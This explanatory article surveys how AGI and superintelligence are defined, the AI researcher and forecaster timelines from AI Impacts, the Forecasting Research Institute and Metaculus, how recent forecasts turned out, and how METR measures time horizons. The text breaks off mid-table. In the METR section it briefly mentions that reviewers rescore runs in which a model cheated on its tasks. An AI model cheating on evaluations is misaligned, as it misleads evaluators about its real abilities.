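# Whether AI will soon surpass human intelligence, and why realistic faces and voices came before reasoning

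## What it would mean for AI to surpass human intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do mental work, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or proving a theorem. For most of the field's history, a machine with the full range of human abilities was a distant hope. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build one in the next decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind.

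People who ask about this prospect often combine the claim that AI may soon exceed human intelligence with two others, that computers already produce realistic voices and avatars (synthetic moving likenesses of people, driven by text, speech or a live AI system) and that machine reasoning lags behind those likenesses. The three claims need different evidence. Researchers test whether a synthetic voice passes for a real one by playing recordings to listeners and counting their mistakes. They test whether reasoning lags by giving AI systems problems and marking the answers. The claim about exceeding human intelligence is a forecast, and nobody can judge it without knowing which event would make it true, because people use "exceeding human intelligence" to mean very different events.

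### Models, training and benchmarks

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a reply. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. Developers set these by training the model, rather than writing the rules it follows. In the simplest form of training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with new examples an enormous number of times.

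Developers usually freeze a model's parameters when training ends, so using the model doesn't change them. A chatbot may still appear to remember a customer because software can place notes or earlier messages in the model's input.

A generative model learns from examples to produce new images, sound, video or text that resemble them. A model trained on photographs of faces produces faces of people who never existed. One trained on recorded speech can produce a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains.

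A language model is a generative model for text. Given some text, it estimates which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text. Further training turns the model into a chatbot that follows instructions. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Given 17 times 24, it might write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, then answer 408. The written steps become part of the model's input, so it can build on them.

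Researchers compare all these systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A good score can mislead if the questions and answers have circulated on the internet, because the model may have been trained on them. For this reason, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, want test items kept private and an independent party to audit the results. They also favour testing the whole system, including any tools it comes with, but concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it.

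### Four names for the finish line

The most common name for human-level AI is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Roughly, it means AI that matches capable humans across most intellectual tasks, but authors set the threshold differently. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. According to Burnell and colleagues, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used an economic definition in its 2018 charter, quoted by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Press reports of December 2024, cited in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), suggested that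 OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, which a popular product could do without any general ability.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the single threshold with a grid that rates how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the levels, a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one better than everyone. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "AGI", used without a qualifier, for the Competent level. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) requires AGI to combine autonomy, generality and intelligence,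 all at or above top human capability. Two people can therefore both predict "AGI" when one means a system that matches a typical skilled adult and the other means one that at least matches the best people alive.

Surveys of AI researchers use a harder standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The wording comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which says HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues kept that sentence for their later surveys and told respondents to leave out tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents were also told to consider feasibility, not adoption, so a machine that could replace every accountant would count even if no firm bought one.

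The same surveys define full automation of labor as the point when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In principle this is nearly the same event as HLMI, because occupations are made up of tasks, and a machine that beats humans at every task should beat them at every occupation. Yet respondents put full automation decades later, a gap that Grace and colleagues call surprising and do not claim to explain. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupations question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons and two further jobs. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some respondents may have pictured only physical work when they read "occupation", or may have estimated when machines would be adopted rather than when automation would be feasible,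 despite the instructions. If any of these explanations is right, small differences in how a question is presented can shift experts' estimates by decades without any change in what they believe about the technology.

Superintelligence goes further than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Genewein and colleagues try to make this more precise, which is difficult because better tools make people more capable. In the extreme case, humanity could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. They therefore hold the human side of the comparison fixed. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, in effect an entire research field, who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. It must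 also finish perhaps ten times faster. A system that only matched experts in every domain would fall somewhere between their AGI and their superintelligence.

### A definition precise enough to score

Most of these definitions would leave two honest people arguing over whether the event had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs regular surveys of AI experts and of forecasters with strong records, needed one that it could put to a panel. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

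- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform the professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

The 2025 baseline keeps the standard from rising as professionals get better tools. The cost cap excludes a system that does a lawyer's work at a thousand times a lawyer's fee, but it is much looser than the corresponding condition in HLMI. Suppose an hour of someone's work costs $60 and a machine does the same work for $100. The machine meets the institute's cost condition but not HLMI's, which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers.

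The institute's question is whether more than half of its own panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, so forecasters are predicting a vote. The institute does not require anyone to test a system on nine-tenths of the tasks in every desk job, and no one is going to do that. A footnote in the post restates the definition as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is harder to meet than the two conditions in one respect, since the 90th percentile is well below the top, and easier in another, since it drops the cost cap and the requirement to pass in every occupation. The two conditions define the system more fully and are the better standard for judging the institute's forecasts.

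### One imagined system, several verdicts

An AI system could prove theorems that no mathematician can prove, and do ordinary office work about as well as a typical employee if its training covered the job, yet be unable to learn anything lasting after training. If a firm with unfamiliar procedures used this system and corrected it every day for a month, it would work the same way at the end of the month as it did at the start.

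| Standard | What it requires | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, as Genewein and colleagues use the term | Median human level on most cognitive tasks | Arguably yes: "most" leaves room for a missing ability |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | No, because typical office work outperforms nobody |
| AGI for the Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional level in every desk occupation, within a cost cap | No |
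| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply | No |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | No |
| Superintelligence | Far above humans in nearly every field | No: mathematics is one field |

If the system improved until it beat most employees at most office jobs and could act without supervision, it could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter even if it still couldn't learn a job by itself. An employer who trains it in advance for each job may not care about that limitation.

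*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tests are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests. They cover ten abilities, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, and the capacity to store new information for the long term. AGI requires full marks on all ten, so an AI that excelled at office work would still fail if it fell short on any of them. The paper calls this human-level AI, as distinct from "economy-level" AI, because the definition concerns mental abilities and does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that definitions of this kind do not state whether a system only has to answer well when prompted or must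 also act on its own.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and argues that AGI has no clear threshold, because abilities arrive at different times. It recommends that governments monitor particular dangerous skills, such as expert-level virology. That is sensible advice for policy, since a system that cannot fold clothes could fail some definitions of AGI and still threaten national security. But it does not help someone who wants to know when machines will overtake people in general. Every date offered for that needs to come with a definition of what counts as overtaking.

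### Human level as a profile

The uneven abilities of AI systems underlie these disagreements. Burnell and colleagues suggest describing a system by a cognitive profile instead of a single level. They list ten faculties and would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then record the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The list treats generation (producing speech, text, movements and other outputs), reasoning and learning as separate faculties. A system could therefore rank near the top for producing lifelike speech and near the bottom for drawing valid conclusions.

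A single score for general intelligence has to combine scores for separate abilities, and the result depends on how they are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten abilities a tenth of the total. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on lasting memory would have an ordinary average of 90%, but its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would be zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses an adjustable exponent to set how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The paper argues for limiting this compensation because, in people, an extreme deficit in one area usually impairs everything else.

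AI's abilities are also uneven within each faculty, in ways that a ten-part list is too coarse to show. Researchers call this jagged intelligence, a phrase that *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI as highly competent in some areas and highly error-prone in neighboring ones, and stresses that users cannot easily tell which are which. The paper's most direct evidence is a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

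*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes another case, in which Claude Code, a programming system from Anthropic, worked on a chess endgame task. It received feedback on its attempts and had already imported chess software that could check whether its positions were legal. A human programmer would have used the software after the first few failures. Claude Code kept using the failing strategy, although it could easily have written the check. People's abilities are uneven too, but people tend to notice their weaknesses and compensate, like a student who works harder after a bad mark. This habit makes it fairly safe to infer one human skill from another, but the same inference often fails for present AI systems.

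It is hard to establish why training leaves such holes in a large system, because researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task requires. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* therefore uses an artificial task with two known layers, the first of which computes five sums from a board of records. A network that learned the second layer acquired only a patchy version of the first, and the gaps accounted for some of its errors. Some errors remained even when the network had the exact sums available for its prediction.

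## When researchers, forecasters and developers expect it

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Their combined forecast in 2016 was a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2061. By December 2024 the date for a 50% chance had moved to 2042, with about two-thirds of the change occurring between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Professional forecasters, a forecasting website and a small poll from October 2026 give other dates, some within five years and some around the middle of the century. Many shorter-range forecasts by the same kinds of people can now be checked, which gives some idea of how far to trust their dates for AGI.

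### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveys every author it can reach who recently published at leading venues for AI research, rather than picking experts by reputation. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2016 and 2022 surveys went to authors from two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the group expanded the pool to six venues and heard from 2,778 people, 15% of those it contacted, compared with 738 the year before.

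AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site, reports that the group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a 10% response rate. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 responses.

The headline year is the year in which the respondents' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%, though it is often described, not quite correctly, as the researchers' median. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to the three points to estimate that person's probability for every other year. It then averages everyone's curves year by year. Suppose three people give HLMI a 90%, a 40% and a 20% chance of being feasible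 by 2040. The average is 50%, so the headline year is 2040, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer. A few people who are confident of an early date can therefore make the headline year earlier. Every curve also approaches 100% eventually, so the method cannot record a belief that HLMI will never come.

Some accounts give the 2022 survey's 50% year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2059 and others as 2060, but both figures come from the same answers. AI Impacts first published 2059, then revised it to 2060 after making small changes to its code and cleaning the data better, as Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote to the 2023 survey. Respondents in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

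The date moved earlier in each of the three repeat surveys. This is weak evidence that the earlier answers were too late, because a forecaster who has properly accounted for the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. The evidence is weak because there were only three revisions, the first moved the date by only a year or two, and a different group of people answered each time.

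### How the question changes the date

AI Impacts asks about timing in two ways. Half the respondents name the year by which they expect each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) to be reached. The other half give a probability for each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The two methods should produce the same curve, but in 2023 their results differed. Among respondents who named years, the forecast reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, or about 2040. Among those who gave probabilities, it took 34 years, or until about 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Even 34 years is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the downward trend holds with either 2023 figure.

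Changing the event being forecast has a larger effect. AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be automated, which is in principle nearly the same event as HLMI. According to Portfolio, the December 2024 respondents gave 2098 as the 50% year, 56 years later than their date for HLMI. The date for occupations has moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023, but in each survey it was well after the HLMI date.

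Differences between the people who answered are unlikely to explain it. AI Impacts assigns most questions at random, and in 2023, 1,714 randomly selected respondents answered the question about HLMI and another 774 answered the one about all occupations. The 2023 answers also don't fit well with the idea that respondents pictured physical work when they read "occupation". Just before giving a date, respondents had to name an existing job that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Computer and mathematical jobs drew the most answers (91), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56), so many of these AI researchers apparently expected work like their own to be among the last to become automatable.

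Anyone who quotes 2042 as the date that AI researchers expect should therefore be prepared to quote 2098 as well.

### Who did not answer

Only 10 to 15% of the people AI Impacts invited responded, and the rest may hold different views. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that the bias is probably small. The group pays respondents, sends many reminders and keeps the invitation vague, describing the 2023 topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question that year, 95% reached the last page. Grace also cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

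The bias that the group could measure made the HLMI date too late. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than respondents from other regions.

Staff of the leading AI companies are probably also under-represented because, according to Portfolio, these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. If these employees are as optimistic as their chief executives, a sample with more of them would give an earlier date.

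The respondents also answered in December 2024, before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, and nobody knows whether they would still say 2042. Grace sees little reason to think the dates are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

### Other groups, other dates

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when it expected AGI, using the institute's own definition, which covers every desk occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier forecasting questions.

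These dates carry a condition that is easy to miss. The median member of each group first gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Panelists then named a year on the assumption that this happens. Among experts, the median forecast under that assumption put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough forecast without the assumption, which is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An even chance of AGI therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, later than the headline date. (The calculation is only approximate, because the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median year.)

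The median also hides wide disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation across all the forecasts in the panel's first surveys came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel's ratings of AI's future importance have also risen. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI will be by 2040 compared with past technologies, on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters who answered both times raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. The most common top choice among these superforecasters moved from a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, in 2025 to a "technology of the century", like electricity, in 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a later survey from May and June,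 but that survey was about possible harms, so the spring figures remain the panel's latest dates for AGI.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who registers, gives much earlier dates. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) reported in March that the site's forecast for "strong AGI" had moved later, to about November 2033. In July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. If "strong AGI" and the "first general AI system" are the same question, as seems likely, the forecast moved about a year earlier between March and July.

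In the most recent and smallest poll, held between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including papers without peer review. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results and Cybernews's definition of AGI: a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The first two groups total 46.6% and all three total 66%, so the median falls in the three-to-five-year band, or roughly 2029 to 2031.

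With only 103 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true median could easily be within two years. The same respondents were less confident about how AGI would come about. Of them, 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6% said the same of superintelligence, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

Developers and some independent forecasters expect very capable systems even sooner. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower event for 2028, AI that can take over the coding at an AI company.

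| Date of survey or forecast | Group | Event | 50% year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | HLMI | 2061 | Grace and colleagues |
| June–August 2022 | 738 authors, same two conferences | HLMI | 2060 (first published as 2059) | Grace and colleagues |
| October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six venues | HLMI | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| December 2024 | 1,580 authors at six venues | HLMI | 2042 | Portfolio |
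| December 2024 | The same survey | Full automation of all occupations | 2098 | Portfolio |
| March 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | "Strong AGI" | About November 2033 | ABC Money |
| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AGI: 90th-percentile professional level in every desk occupation, within a cost cap | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
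| July 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | 103 researchers polled by Cybernews | AGI: a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | About 2029–2031 (worked out from the shares) | Playtech |

Some of this spread comes from different definitions. Cybernews asked about "a wide range" of tasks, which present systems arguably manage, and more than a fifth of its respondents thought AGI had already arrived. But definitions cannot explain why the AI Impacts date for HLMI is earlier than the panel's date for AGI. HLMI should come later, because it also covers physical work and has a stricter cost condition. The researchers who put it at 2042 also answered before the progress of 2025 and 2026, which the panel had seen, and this too should have made their date later. Averaging curves may have pulled the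 AI Impacts date forward, as in the example with three people. Otherwise the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

### How recent forecasts turned out

No group has a track record on AGI itself, so the only way to compare their skill is to look at forecasts whose dates have passed. Benjamin Todd, who joined the institute's panel in August 2025, collected many of these in October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the conclusion suits his general outlook, but he also criticises his own forecasts for being too slow.

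| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
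| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, not yet formally validated |

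The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that level almost immediately. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may account for the difference. According to a note below the institute's post, the hard section has only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast was clearly too low on either figure, but a score on 15 problems is a rough measure of how much programming ability had improved.

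FrontierMath consists of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. Todd expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, and AI came close to that in September 2026. At least one group forecast accurately over a shorter period. In Metaculus's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, the latest estimate from 22 forecasters was 42.4%, and the actual figure was about 40%. But forecasting a year or less ahead is easier, and anyone who updated late in the year would have seen most of the progress.

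A time horizon is the length of task an AI can handle, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR publishes one figure for tasks a model completes half the time and a lower one for tasks it completes 80% of the time. The 80% figure stood at 1.5 hours when the institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026. It doubled on 8 May, before the survey closed, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast could still prove right, but most of the increase it predicted had already happened with more than seven months of the year left. The median superforecaster expected a horizon of eight hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2037.

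Even very bullish forecasters underestimated AI revenue. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AGI comes very soon, projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion by then. Todd tried to correct for this by forecasting revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, which he now thinks may be too high.

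The largest apparent error concerns mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take another 27 years, until about 2050, to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a large prize. A year later the estimate was about 2054. Forecasters on the institute's panel were closer. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a very hard mathematical problem by 2030. Murphy and colleagues report a 60% chance that it would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to do so, by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

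In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved it and warns that validation could take several years. By October, OpenAI also claimed to have solved hundreds of other long-standing problems. If the Navier–Stokes proof turns out to have a gap, the researchers' forecast of 2054 will look less wrong, but it will still be hard to defend.

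### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd traces his own errors to two mistakes. AI's scores had begun to rise faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he did not know whether this would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. The faster rate continued. He also counted progress in percentage points. If a benchmark score doubles at regular intervals while it is low, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first step and expects another two-point gain from 10% will predict 12% when the trend leads to 20%.

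The institute reports that subject experts and superforecasters had also made forecasts that were too low before 2025, on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. But superforecasters may not be worse judges than experts in general, although Todd's ranking might suggest they are. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions they had answered in 2022 and found the two groups about equally accurate. That tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, where an expert in AI has no advantage.

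### Forecasts that came too early

Some forecasts failed in the other direction. Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades this as a miss, along with three others:

- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
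- OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Only one of the five forecasts that the site had settled by September 2026 came true, the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site tracks the "loudest" public predictions, so it probably makes forecasters in general look rasher than they are. Todd judges company leaders less harshly, estimating that events they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

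The one forecast on the list that came true was about a mathematics competition with marked answers, while the four that failed were about whole jobs, a share of all programming work, or intelligence in general. The panel's worst underestimates were on benchmarks. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Recent forecasts have therefore tended to underestimate how well AI can do on tests, and the boldest ones expected it to change people's work too soon.

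Vague forecasts can't be checked this way. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027" and no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to score it. Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and he counts one with several conditions as right only if it meets all of them. Of his previous ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But he can't apply that rule to "AGI 2027" without a definition.

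### Songs before theorems

The AI Impacts surveys also show the order in which researchers expected AI to gain abilities. In 2023, researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, with around 250 people answering for each. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year. The combined forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to write a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician by 2028.

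The respondents expected tasks that require advanced reasoning to take AI much longer. They estimated 12 years for replicating a high-quality machine learning paper, 19 for researching and writing one, and 22 for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. They expected the famous unsolved problems to take the longest of the 39 tasks, at 27 years.

Still, the researchers expected some reasoning to arrive as early as imitation. They thought AI would build an entire website for processing payments, which requires a long series of correct decisions, by about the same year as the song. They also expected some tasks to be delayed by things other than reasoning. They put installing the electrical wiring in a new house 17 years away, later than replicating a research paper. Overall, they expected machines to imitate a pop star and do routine programming soon, and to do original research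 a generation later.

If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, then within three years of the survey AI will have completed the task respondents ranked last, and before the date they gave for the song. It was reasonable in 2023 to expect convincing imitation long before advanced mathematics, but respondents seem to have badly overestimated the delay.

### From benchmark scores to AGI

Many experts do not seem to base their AGI dates on what they expect from benchmarks. So if they expected a FrontierMath score about four years too late, we can't infer that their AGI dates need the same correction.

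*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to expect higher benchmark scores. But it notes that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI late, if they think benchmarks measure little of what AGI requires. It gives the examples of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take several decades. They differ mainly over how much a high score shows about progress toward AGI, so a high score gives Erdil little reason to change his date.

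The AI Impacts surveys suggest that researchers also treat individual tasks and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) separately. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The following year it moved another five years earlier, while the date for solving a famous mathematics problem moved later. Since HLMI includes all these tasks, the respondents cannot have been deriving its date from the dates they gave for the tasks.

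Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. He now counts this among his mistakes, because the claimed proofs arrived so soon after the high scores. Benchmark results were therefore a better guide in mathematics than he expected. They may be less reliable for other work, because the institute's definition of AGI covers every desk occupation, including many where work can't be checked step by step like a proof.

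Forecasts about work are a better comparison for AGI than forecasts about benchmarks, and their errors were smaller. FrontierMath scores reached almost three times Todd's forecast, whereas AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks when most forecasters expected 4%. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' figure five months early, and most forecasters were about right on employment and economic output. The comparison is loose because these quantities have different units and the forecasts covered different periods. It suggests the panel's date of 2050 may well be too late, but it doesn't justify bringing that date forward by as much as the benchmark errors would imply.

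## The case that it will happen within a few years

Most people who expect AI to overtake human intelligence within a few years base their forecast on trends and don't claim to know exactly what human intelligence requires. AI companies have put more resources into each generation of models, measured ability has risen too, and these forecasters see nothing likely to stop the rise soon. In March 2025 Todd listed four methods behind the rise: training on text, training by trial and error on tasks, letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and connecting it to software for carrying out long jobs. He expected all four to keep working through 2028, and he reports that so far they have.

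The argument needs a measure of ability that has no upper limit. Benchmark scores stop at 100%, and a rise from 60% to 80% shows little about how much harder a model's tasks can now be. METR's time horizon measures ability by task length, which has no ceiling in principle, and it has become the best-known evidence for fast progress. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people funded mainly by private philanthropy. It accepts free computing credits, but not money, from the major AI companies whose models it tests.

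### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person took two hours and another took eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.

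METR then connects an AI model to software that gives it tools, and runs it six times on each task. A program marks the results, and reviewers rescore runs in which the model cheated. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The curve uses the logarithm of the length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten to twenty. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

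A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

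The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it was 3.1 hours, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, objects that 50% is a low bar and points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR has no data at 95% or 99%.

The kind of curve METR uses gives a rough estimate of those figures. On this curve, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*H*/*t*)^*k*, where *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80% give a *k* of about 0.85, which puts the 95% horizon at about half an hour and the 99% horizon at about four minutes. These last two figures are only illustrative, because METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure success at 99%. But METR finds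 very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher rates. If so, AI will reach each milestone later when the required success rate is higher, but the horizon will grow about as fast.

### From seconds to at least 16 hours

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
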